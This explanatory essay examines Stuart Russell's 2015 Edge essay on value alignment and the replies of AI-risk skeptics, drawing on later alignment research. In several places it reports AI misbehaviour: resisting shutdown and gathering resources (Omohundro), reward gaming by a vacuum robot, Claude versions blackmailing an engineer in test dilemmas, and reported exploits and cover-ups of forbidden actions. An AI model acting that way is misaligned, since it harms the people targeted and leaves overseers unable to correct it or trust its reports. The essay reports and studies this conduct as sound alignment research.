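# Stuart Russell and the AI-risk skeptics in Edge's 2015 question about machines that think

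## What did Edge ask in 2015, and who answered?

Edge was an online magazine where scientists and other writers set out ideas for a general audience. In January 2015 it published a large collection of short essays answering the question "What do you think about machines that think?" Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered that a machine can be excellent at pursuing a goal and still do great harm if the goal does not match what people value. Three other contributors dismissed most or all of the worry about AI, for different reasons. They were the physicist Lawrence Krauss, the information scientist Bart Kosko, and Roger Schank, a computer scientist who tried to make programs imitate human memory. Skeptics about the danger did not necessarily doubt the technology. Krauss, for example, saw no obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine and was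 looking forward to meeting one.

### The question and its prompt

The literary agent John Brockman published and edited Edge. The site opened in 1996 as the online version of a discussion circle called The Reality Club, according to Technology Bloggers' *The Edge of Knowledge*. From 1998 on, Brockman put a new question to the circle every January. Each question usually drew more than a hundred essays, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Edge Question 02015* (2015). In 2006 the question was "What is your dangerous idea?" and in 2009 it was "What will change everything?" One contributor wrote, in an article that Edge excerpted in *Edge in the News*, that Brockman sent a single question to about 200 thinkers and posted all the answers. Brockman chose people he thought worth asking, so an essay's inclusion is no evidence that anybody checked its argument.

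Brockman (2015), in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, opened the prompt by setting aside the 1980s philosophers' debate over whether computers can "really" think or be conscious. People were now discussing, he wrote, how to deal with AIs that many believed already existed. He borrowed the term "superintelligence" from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for a machine far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Such machines could pose "existential risks", meaning risks of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A wave of unemployment would not normally count. Brockman described the possible outcome with the title of a book by the astronomer Martin Rees, *Our Final Hour*, and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."

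Edge then asked whether AIs would want civil rights, whether they have feelings, what kind of government an AI would choose for us, and whether we and the machines would count each other among those who deserve empathy. A contributor could answer these questions without addressing the one about extinction, and vice versa. Many contributors also responded to the headline question by discussing what the word "think" means. Kosko and Schank both began by denying that machines think at all.

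Brockman also asked contributors to avoid discussing science fiction, naming *Blade Runner*, *2001*, *Her* and *The Matrix*. Not all of them did. Schank, for example, titled his essay "Machines That Think Are In The Movies".

### The months before

The alarm that Brockman was reacting to had built up over the previous year. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. On 2 August the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reproduces the post. By late October Musk was comparing work on AI to summoning a demon, as Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014) reported. Hawking's sentence about the end of the human race followed in early December, a few weeks before the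 Edge question went up.

It is hard to say how much of this came from Bostrom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, thought Musk's and Hawking's comments seemed heavily informed by his book. But the book can't fully explain their fears, because CNBC ran an article on those fears in June, before the book came out.

Edge had hosted an earlier round of the argument. On 14 November 2014 it published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier, who had visited Brockman with the news about Musk and Hawking on his mind. Lanier (2014) did not object to the algorithms, and had worked on face recognition himself. He argued that the damage came from the mythology around them, a half-religious story in which programs are turning into a new form of life that will surpass us. In his account, researchers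 who believe the story overpromise, and every few years the disappointment wrecks funding and careers. Customers who believe it defer to recommendations that nobody can check. If people have spent years choosing books from Amazon's suggestions, the company cannot tell how far their choices reflect their own taste, because it doesn't know what they would have picked without the suggestions.

Lanier's most serious charge was economic. Translation programs match new text against examples from millions of human translators, and they need fresh examples every day because slang and current events change. As long as the public thinks of the program as a freestanding mind, it overlooks the translators, and nobody pays them for their examples.

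To address whether AI might destroy us, Lanier imagined a cheap drone, easy to print at home, that could fly up to a person and kill them. He saw no important difference between swarms of these drones sent by disaffected teenagers or terrorists and swarms sent by an AI. He argued that the danger is in the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, and that worrying about the algorithm lets society avoid the uncomfortable political job of controlling such devices.

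This is a fair argument for controlling the drones, whoever flies them. It is a weaker argument against worrying about AI, because it considers different attackers but only one kind of attack. A more capable attacker might find other devices once the drones were gone, or talk people into supplying them. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) makes this objection in an aside, comparing Lanier's view to the belief that humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not their intelligence. The comparison is a little too simple, since hands surely helped, but other animals have hands too and don't rule the planet.

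Eighteen people commented on Lanier's talk, including Krauss and Russell. Russell, who commented late, warned against declaring a technology impossible shortly before somebody invents it. Musk also left a comment on Edge, but it later disappeared from the site. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* preserved part of it, including his estimate that something seriously dangerous might happen within five years, or ten at most. The Open Philanthropy Project, which funds research, cited the exchange as broadly representative of the arguments it had seen against taking AI risk seriously.

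### How many answered

Edge's 2015 question drew 187 answers from 192 people. Three of the answers were written by pairs of authors and one by the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The heading on Edge's own page, "186 Responses", is one short of the list below it. Other reports of the number vary. Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects* gives 182 near the top of the article and 186 at the bottom, and a 2018 press notice that Edge collected in *Edge in the News* gives 175. The Marginalian (2015) counted 192 thinkers, and other accounts say "nearly 200".

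The answers totaled 131,500 words by Edge's count, an average of about 700 each. That is enough to state a position and give a reason or two, but it leaves almost no room for evidence and none for answering objections at length.

The book, *What to Think About Machines That Think*, followed in October 2015. Because its essays fill 541 pages, MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* lists only the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. The list includes Russell, Kosko and Schank, but not Krauss, because he is a physicist.

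### Utility, by way of the airport

Russell's essay relies on the concept of a utility function, which AI researchers share with economists. A utility function, or objective, gives every outcome a number, so that engineers can build a machine to seek outcomes with high numbers. Since a machine can seldom be certain what an action will lead to, it uses expected utility, the average utility of the action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Norvig (2015) described the procedure in *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms We Design*. The system estimates the current state of the world, considers the actions open to it, simulates where each might lead, and takes the one with the best distribution of outcomes.

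A route planner might have to choose between two roads to the airport. The motorway takes 30 minutes nine times out of ten, but 90 minutes when there has been a crash. The back road always takes 40. If the utility function subtracts one point for each minute, the planner picks the motorway, because it takes (0.9 × 30) + (0.1 × 90) = 36 minutes on average.

Now suppose the check-in desk closes in an hour, and the planner scores each outcome 1 if the driver catches the plane and 0 if not. The motorway has an expected utility of 0.9 and the back road has 1, so the planner picks the back road. If the planner counts minutes instead, a driver who wants to catch the plane will miss one flight in ten, even though the roads are the same and the arithmetic is correct. People who write about value alignment are concerned with this kind of gap between what a machine pursues and what people value.

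### The four authors

Russell had written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, who by 2015 was director of research at Google. The textbook taught a great many students to think of AI as the design of agents that maximize expected utility, so Russell was partly criticizing what he himself had taught. He was also not neutral by 2015, since MIRI counted him among its advisors.

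Krauss, a theoretical physicist at Arizona State University, came to the subject from outside. *What, Me Worry?* (Krauss, 2015) has as its main technical content a calculation about electric power. He had also responded directly to Musk and Hawking in an interview for Big Think's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Fear a Robot Apocalypse*, where he pointed out that robots could not yet fold laundry and said he wanted to know whether conscious computers would do physics the way humans do.

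Kosko and Schank both worked on AI but took opposite approaches to it. Kosko, a professor of electrical engineering and law at the University of Southern California, had written books called *Fuzzy Thinking* and *Noise*, and he saw the field as a branch of statistics. Kosko (2015) traces the most popular learning methods of the day to work several decades old in *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*. He also remarks that carefully injected noise can speed up learning, a detail only a specialist would mention.

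Schank, an emeritus professor of computer science, psychology and education at Northwestern University, thought little of the statistical approach and placed himself on what he called the "let's copy humans" side of AI. *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (Schank, 2015) describes a system he was building to imitate the way people are reminded of stories. His team had recorded thousands of stories on video, on subjects such as defense, medicine and programming. People indexed each story by the points it makes and the goals and problems it involves, and the program matched those labels to whatever a user was trying to do. Schank was willing to call this AI, but he would not say that the program thinks, because only people could do the indexing and the computer did not know what it was saying.

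A year earlier, Edge had asked which scientific idea was ready for retirement, and Schank (2014) had nominated his own field in an answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that building a machine just like a person was a bad idea and that nobody had ever really tried it. His 2015 dismissal of the danger has some of the same weariness. He thought that the interesting kind of AI had lost its funding in the 1980s and that the press was now frightened of the other kind.

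### The other answers

Opinion elsewhere in the collection ranged from alarm to boredom. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, called machines very bad at thinking for now and declined to guess when that would change, but he held that superintelligence could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, expected trouble from even quite ordinary goals. He argued that most systems will meet their goals better if they stop people from turning them off and gather money and computing power, so careless designers should expect that behavior. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a co-founder of MIRI, warned in *The Value Loading Problem* that we get what we program, which is not necessarily what we wanted. He imagined a machine that learns to value smiling humans and ends up covering the universe with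 tiny smiley faces.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, formerly head of MIT's AI laboratory, thought such fears "not even remotely well grounded". In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger*, Brooks (2015) argued that people watch a machine do one task and assume it knows everything a human who did that task would know. In 2014, a program could label a photograph of a baby, but it was useless for telling a robot where to hold the bottle. Norvig's doubts were milder. He accepted that a system with the wrong description of our desires will give the wrong results, but replied that this is an old problem, familiar from constitutions and stock markets as well as software. He worried most about rapid unemployment.

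Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, stood between the two groups. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion—And How to Prevent One*, Dietterich (2015) argued that runaway self-improvement will not happen by accident. It would take a system that experiments on the world, discovers new shortcuts in computation, designs new machines that use them, and then gives those machines the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. Dietterich considered only the last step dangerous and wanted people to keep control of it. The DeepMind founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), expected human-level AI to take a generation of work and welcomed the time this would leave to consider safety. The physicist Freeman Dyson replied in under fifty words that thinking machines probably were not coming and that, if he was wrong, his thoughts on them were worthless.

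In *Edge Essay*, a blog post of 26 January 2015, Omohundro (2015) mentioned that the contributors had not seen one another's responses before submitting their own, so their answers were not a debate. Schank had not read Russell's argument when he wrote that nothing we can produce should frighten anyone, and Russell conceded nothing by not addressing Kosko's history of algorithms. Russell and Krauss had both commented on the same talk two months earlier, but Kosko and Schank had not.

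## What did Russell argue?

Russell began his answer, which Edge published as *Will They Make Us Better People?*, by saying that AI researchers want to build machines that are better at making decisions. In the modern view, he wrote, this means maximizing expected utility. He then corrected himself, saying that researchers take a utility function as given, treating its source as outside their work, and write algorithms that maximize its expectation. They also develop methods for perceiving the world and predicting the results of actions. Progress in all these areas seemed to him to be accelerating.

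So a machine can get better at pursuing its goal without making better decisions. A faster processor doesn't help a driver catch a plane if the route planner judges routes by travel time instead of by whether the driver will make the flight. Russell's own example was the paper-clip machine, already well known by 2015. Its only goal is to maximize the number of paper clips, so it may invent incredible technologies while turning all the matter it can reach into paper clips. Its decisions, he wrote, are "still just plain dumb". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a more everyday example from Russell's textbook with Norvig. If designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again.

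Russell thought his colleagues had a ready excuse for such cases, that the AI system makes great decisions and isn't at fault if its utility function is wrong. He asked why it isn't at fault. A taxi driver who is asked to get to the airport as fast as possible and runs over a cyclist can't plead that the passenger never mentioned cyclists. We expect people to learn what others care about as well as how the world works. The argument doesn't depend on whether "fault" is the right word for a program. Operations research and economics also take the utility function as given, which does little harm when a manager reads the program's answer before anyone acts on it, but when the machine acts by itself, nobody is there to notice that the answer is stupid.

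Russell added that misalignment becomes more serious as machines become more capable, and might even end the species if they surpass us. He stated this in a sentence and credited the argument to Omohundro, Bostrom and others. He also had a nearer reason for working on value alignment, which was that robots in the home and cars without drivers will have to act on many of the same values as the people around them. (To those who saw no conceivable risk for centuries, he replied with a story about nuclear physics.)

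### What the objective leaves out

Two months earlier, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Lanier's talk, Russell explained why a wrong objective should do harm instead of just failing to help. He considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. Such a system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. He compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

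The variables outside the objective change because they usually share a limited resource with the others, such as time, money or attention. Suppose that speed and care both start at 5 and can't add up to more than 10, and that people value √speed + √care, which starts at 4.47. Someone tells a machine to raise speed and doesn't mention care. If the machine can move only 1 unit from care to speed, the value falls to √6 + √4 = 4.45, which hardly anyone would notice. If it can move 5 units, care drops to zero and the value falls to √10 = 3.16. The objective is equally wrong in both cases. Each unit moved also lowers the value by more than the one before, from 0.02 for the first to 0.84 for the fifth. A test of the weaker machine would therefore be poor evidence about the stronger one.

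Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI risk, objected that extremes do not always follow. A machine that maximizes the number of widgets without limit may want to take over the world and turn everything to widget production, but a machine with a target of 15 widgets might just do its job. In the illustration, a machine with a target speed of 6 would stop at 4.45. Armstrong then found a problem with his own objection. Suppose the utility function is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets. Its expected value equals minus the variance of w, minus the squared gap between the average of w and 15. Ordinary good management closes the gap, but accidents can still change the number of widgets, so the machine can gain by driving the variance toward zero, for instance by building spare factories or taking control of its suppliers. Once the variance is small, the machine has little more to gain,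 so even a modest penalty for interfering might stop it.

Russell had written "often", and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when "often" becomes "always". Their model has a person who cares about a number of attributes of the world, and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but uses up resources. They proved that the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any level one cares to name if two conditions hold:

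- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.)
- At least one attribute that the objective omits can fall low enough to do that much damage.

Diminishing returns are typically enough to meet the first condition. It holds if each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility, relative to its cost, as the person gets more of it, provided that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to cost, and that the cost of an extra unit never approaches zero. The illustration stops at 3.16 because of the second condition, as care cannot fall below zero. If a law kept care at 4 or more, the loss would stop at 4.45.

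Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a recommendation system as their example. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can add up to no more than 100. An even split gives 5 of each, or 20 in total. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two fall to zero, the best possible total is about 14. In their simulation, the designers' utility rises for a while before it falls, so early results would look like success.

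The theorem describes the outcome once the robot has optimized as far as it can, so it can't be used to predict how soon the damage comes. It also assumes that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the outcome improves if the robot keeps the unmentioned attributes constant, although this is hard to do without a list of them. It also improves if the person keeps updating the objective to cover whatever matters most at the moment. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or interfere with the updates.

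*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how capability affects the danger of fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions themselves. If a humanoid robot runs on a random, untrained network, it falls over and lies there. If a superintelligent robot pursues a random objective, it does all it can to rearrange the world to fit that objective, and the result may look nothing like the world we know. Real objectives are better than random ones, but Marklund and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a safe one would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. They also proved that limiting the machine's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. This fits the illustration, where the machine that can move 1 unit does almost no harm, but it offers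 little reassurance to anyone who hopes to build the machine that can move 5.

Russell admitted in 2015 that nobody yet understood the extent to which greater capability magnifies small errors in alignment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which a small error keeps an agent from pursuing its real goal. The agent can collect a large reward by reaching that goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The designers' only mistake is to grant a twentieth of that reward for each step spent at an instrumental goal, one that matters only because it helps achieve another goal. Suppose the real goal gives a reward of 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps. Pursuing it yields about 0.1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal yields 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. This constructed example doesn't show how common such errors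 are, but it does show that a nearly right objective doesn't always produce nearly right behavior.

### Coffee, tea and assistance games

Russell wanted the machine to learn the utility function instead of receiving it. He suggested a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone values from what they do. For example, a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns something about how desirable coffee is in some circumstances. The robot should learn how to act so that the people around it get what they value, without coming to want coffee itself.

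The next year Russell, Hadfield-Menell and two other Berkeley colleagues expressed this idea mathematically in the paper that retells the vacuum story. They pointed out that the plain version of the method has a second flaw, besides the risk that the robot will learn to seek coffee for itself. It assumes that the person is behaving efficiently, as if the robot weren't there. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody to make it, because a good teacher explains the steps and points out where the spare beans are.

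Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game with two players, a human and a robot. Only the human knows the reward function, but both players receive the human's reward. Researchers now often call these "assistance games." The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming in either behavior. The robot's best behavior depends only on the current state of the world and its current beliefs about what the human wants.

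In one of their examples, a human values a paper clip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and unknown to the robot. The human first makes two items, in any mixture, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose that θ is 0.52 and that the robot initially considers all values equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paper clips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paper clips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot understands this as a sign of near-indifference, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 in the first round but gains 3.2 in the second. Standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for this strategy, because it assumes that the human chooses the first two items without considering the robot.

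Most work on assistance games has used only a few possible reward functions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used a much larger set in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant has to help a human build a structure without seeing the human's plan. On structures that were not in the training data, the new algorithm produced more effective assistants than a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The "human" in this comparison was a program that imitates people and had a definite plan. This is a real advance on the example of paper clips and staples, but people who ask for help with their lives seldom have such a detailed plan.

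Russell conceded much of this in 2015. Humans are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", he wrote, and their values vary by region. Weakness of will is a particular problem for a method that infers values from behavior. A robot watching a smoker who is trying to quit might conclude that it should buy more cigarettes. Even perfectly consistent behavior generally fits many reward functions, so the robot needs another assumption to choose among them.

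### Five reasons for optimism

Russell was nevertheless hopeful, and he gave five reasons:

1. There is plenty of data about what people do and, crucially, about what they think of what people do.
2. Machines can share what they learn about values, as far as people share the values.
3. Companies have a strong economic incentive to solve the problem as machines move into people's homes and streets.
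4. Learning human values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.
5. Designers can give a machine very broad initial beliefs about what people might value and make it averse to risk. Before doing anything serious, it would then talk with us at length and explore our literature and history to find out what we want.

Language models have since provided a test of several of these reasons. The data was available, and a model trained on much of what people have written learns a great deal about what they approve of. Russell also looks right on the fourth reason as far as knowledge goes, though whether a model acts on that knowledge is a separate question.

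In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older versions of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, in fictional dilemmas where the model could advance its assigned goal by misbehaving, for example by blackmailing an engineer. They attribute the failures mainly to gaps in safety training. At the time, nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chat, so a model with tools and a job to do relied on what it had learned from general text, which includes a lot of science fiction about AIs that behave badly. Russell's plentiful data about human attitudes also contains our fears about robots, and a model can learn to act them out.

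Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues then matched the 1% rate with one twenty-eighth as much text, using conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations were much less like the test, but the model trained on them also did better on a separate, broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude (its statement of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

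This is encouraging for Russell, since explaining values to a machine worked better than training it to take the right actions. But the models still gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, which suggests they learned the description better than they adopted it. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

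Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can go through identical alignment training and come out with different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they read beforehand. Inverse reinforcement learning has long had the same problem, because the same good behavior fits more than one set of values and something else has to determine which set the machine learns. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, were gloomier by the end of the year. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This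 account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who found some training that carries over well, because Lindsey was describing how often training doesn't.

The economic incentive is also real, and Anthropic's work is partly a product of it. But the incentive is strongest for failures that somebody measures. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas close to the test improved the test score but did little for results on the separate audits, so a company in a hurry could easily raise the score without making its model safer. Sharing what a model learns has become trivial because every copy has the same training, but the copies also share its mistakes.

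Russell's fifth reason would do the most for safety, but it is the one that current practice follows least. In the common method that Marklund and colleagues describe, developers collect people's choices between alternatives, fit a network that predicts them, and derive a reward function from it. That is close to what Russell proposed. But developers then train the model to score highly on this function, which makes it a fixed objective of the kind he criticized and removes the uncertainty that was supposed to make the machine stop and ask. Developers do correct the objective from one model to the next, which is a slow version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy and may be adequate while the models are weak enough for mistakes to be survivable. evhub (2025) takes a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post that began as a document for Anthropic's staff. It describes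 most current models as "pretty well aligned", but evhub remains very worried about future ones.

### Whose values?

Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, objected to Russell's phrase "aligned with human values" in an essay on AI alignment, on the grounds that people disagree and so there are no such values. He then published Russell's answer. Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI* that Russell said nobody he knew in the field believed in a single universal set of values to put into machines. Russell used "values" to mean roughly what economists mean by utility, which is how desirable anything is to somebody, "from pizza to paradise". He had switched to the word "preferences" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* to avoid the confusion. He argued that a machine could learn a separate model of preferences for each person on Earth, and that this is not too much to ask when Facebook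 already keeps over two billion profiles.

A machine that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would then respect differences in preferences automatically. For example, an action that affected only Chinese people would reflect Chinese preferences. Conflicting preferences require trade-offs whoever decides, be it an AI, the United Nations or God. Russell also pointed out that human survival is not a moral dilemma, and that a machine could get most real dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe.

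That last point is a good answer on extinction, because most people would prefer to live, even if they agree on little else. It is less satisfying for outcomes short of extinction. Adding up utilities requires comparing one person's with another's, and choosing a sum over, say, special protection for the worst off is itself a value judgment on which people differ. Russell seems to rely on more than the sum when he remarks that your right to life trumps somebody's deeply held religious belief that requires killing you. If enough people held that belief strongly enough, the sum might favor killing you. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) note in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical discussion of alignment concerns one person and one machine. The office-supplies game fits that description, so it doesn't address what the robot should make when two people want different supplies.

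## Were the skeptics right that thinking machines were far off?

The more capable a machine is, the more harm a wrong objective does. A skeptic could therefore accept everything Russell said about objectives and still not worry, provided that capable machines were a century away. Krauss estimated how long they would take to arrive. Kosko and Schank gave no dates, but both thought the machines of 2015 just did fast arithmetic and expected that to continue.

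### Krauss and the ten-terawatt computer

In a simple physics thought experiment, Krauss estimated that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind, built with the electronics of the day, would need more than 10 terawatts, which is within a factor of two of the power that all of humanity uses. A brain runs on about 10 watts, so the gap is a factor of 10¹². Computing per watt had been doubling about every three years, so closing the gap would take 40 doublings (2⁴⁰ is roughly 10¹²), or 120 years. He doubted that engineers could manage so many doublings without changing the way computers work.

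The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on the 10-terawatt figure, for which the essay gives no source. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, worked backward from it. The average computer then in use spent about 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most published estimates of what a brain does. As a quicker check, Sandberg noted that graphics processors could already transcribe speech fairly well. A few graphics cards would draw roughly one hundred-billionth of 10 terawatts, and transcribing speech, though a small part of what a brain does, is hardly that small a part.

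Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate the answer. He most trusted the method that counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. The table shows how much power each amount of computing would take. The first two rows use Sandberg's figures, and the last uses Nvidia's specification for the H100, an AI chip released in 2022.

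| Hardware | Energy per operation | Power for 10¹⁵ operations/s | Power for 10²¹ operations/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average computer, mid-2010s | 25 nJ | 25 megawatts | 25 terawatts |
| Titan X graphics card | 0.04 nJ | 40 kilowatts | 40 gigawatts |
| H100 AI chip | 0.0007 nJ | 700 watts | 700 megawatts |

Krauss's figure is plausible only in the top right corner of the table, which combines a very high estimate for the brain with hardware that was already a poor choice for the job. Real systems use more power than the table shows, because chips seldom reach their rated speed and memory takes power too. But these overheads would have to multiply the H100's 700 watts by more than ten billion to reach 10 terawatts.

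The estimate has a second problem, even if the 10 terawatts are correct. The 120 years is the wait until a computer is as energy-efficient as a brain, and nobody needs a computer to be that efficient. A data center can supply 10 megawatts. On Krauss's own figures, a machine that could think on that much power is 20 doublings of efficiency away, or 60 years. If efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, the rate Sandberg cites, the wait is 31 years. Sandberg also doubted that a machine has to use energy the way a brain does. A person needs about an hour to add up a thousand numbers, and a computer needs microseconds.

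Krauss wrote that, logistics aside, he could imagine no other impediment in principle to a truly self-aware machine. So without the 10-terawatt figure, his essay gives little reason to expect a long wait. Carlsmith's report has a better argument for skeptics. He stresses that having enough hardware doesn't provide the software, which may be very hard to create.

### Kosko's old algorithms

Kosko wrote that machines approximate functions, meaning that they turn inputs into outputs. A calculator's square-root button turns 9 into 3, and a trained network turns a photograph into 1 if your face is in it and 0 if it isn't. He thought the real advance had come from circuit density doubling every two years or so, with no contribution from fundamentally new algorithms. To support this, he described the two methods he considered most popular.

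The first, k-means clustering, sorts data into k groups. To split the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 into two groups, it can start with 1 and 2 as provisional centers. It assigns each number to the nearer center, so 1 is alone and the other three are together. It then moves each center to the average of its group, which puts the centers at 1 and 7. Now 2 is nearer to the first center, so it moves to that group. The centers shift to 1.5 and 9.5, and nothing changes after that. People have used this procedure since at least the 1960s.

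The second, backpropagation, needs a teacher who supplies the right answers. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by 0.5 and then by 0.4. An input of 2 gives an output of 0.4, but the right answer is 1. The algorithm works backward from the error to find how much a slight change in each multiplier would reduce it, and adjusts each one in proportion. With a modest step size, the multipliers become about 0.60 and 0.52, and the output rises to 0.62. In a large network, the algorithm repeats this for every parameter over many examples. Kosko compared a single adjustment to choosing your next action by its minuscule effect on the interest rate of a 10-year US bond.

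He argued that both methods are special cases of expectation-maximization, or EM, a standard algorithm for fitting a statistical model when some of the data is missing. EM alternates between estimating the missing part from the current model and refitting the model to the completed data, and the fit never gets worse between rounds. In k-means, the missing part is which group each point belongs to. EM normally gives each point a probability of belonging to each group, and k-means is the limiting case where every probability is 0 or 1. Backpropagation matches EM less closely. The missing part is the state of the network's inner units, and backpropagation takes only a small step toward a better fit each time. Kosko was still making this argument in 2020, when he and two colleagues published it for a generalized version of EM.

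So he is right about where the methods came from, but that doesn't support his conclusion that any intelligence involved is "just ordinary statistics after all". EM describes how a network gets its parameters, not what the finished network can do. And "approximates a function" is too broad to be useful for forecasting, since a mathematician who answers a question is also turning an input into an output.

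Kosko's prediction is easier to test. He called it a good bet that tomorrow's thinking machines would be old algorithms running on faster computers. Developers still train language models with backpropagation, an old algorithm. He was also right that computing power would be important. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing behind language models grew by seven orders of magnitude in about a decade, while better algorithms contributed a little over four.

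But four orders of magnitude is a lot to leave out. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find where the gains came from, and most of the individual improvements were small. The largest came from switching from LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, to the Transformer, a 2017 design that lets each word draw directly on the others. Better choices about how much data to give a model of a given size also helped. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that all the changes they could account for made training about 3,360 times as efficient as with an LSTM, and that these two made up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, but a company that had taken Kosko's bet literally would still have needed far more computers.

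The same experiments partly support Kosko. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the new algorithm would have been a much smaller improvement without faster machines.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly algorithms improve each year. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and fitted the equation C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is the computing used to train it, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of models, each built with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This figure is very uncertain,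 with estimates from 1 to 50. If the factor were 1, better algorithms would have made no difference and Kosko would be right, but the Transformer result makes that hard to believe.

The term "algorithmic progress" usually includes better data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and models by training each year's public model recipe on each year's public dataset. At a fairly small scale, they found that better data made training 12 times as efficient from 2019 to 2025, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Kosko could reasonably say that this reduces the role of new algorithms. But it doesn't help his case for faster computers, because more carefully filtered data improves training on any computer.

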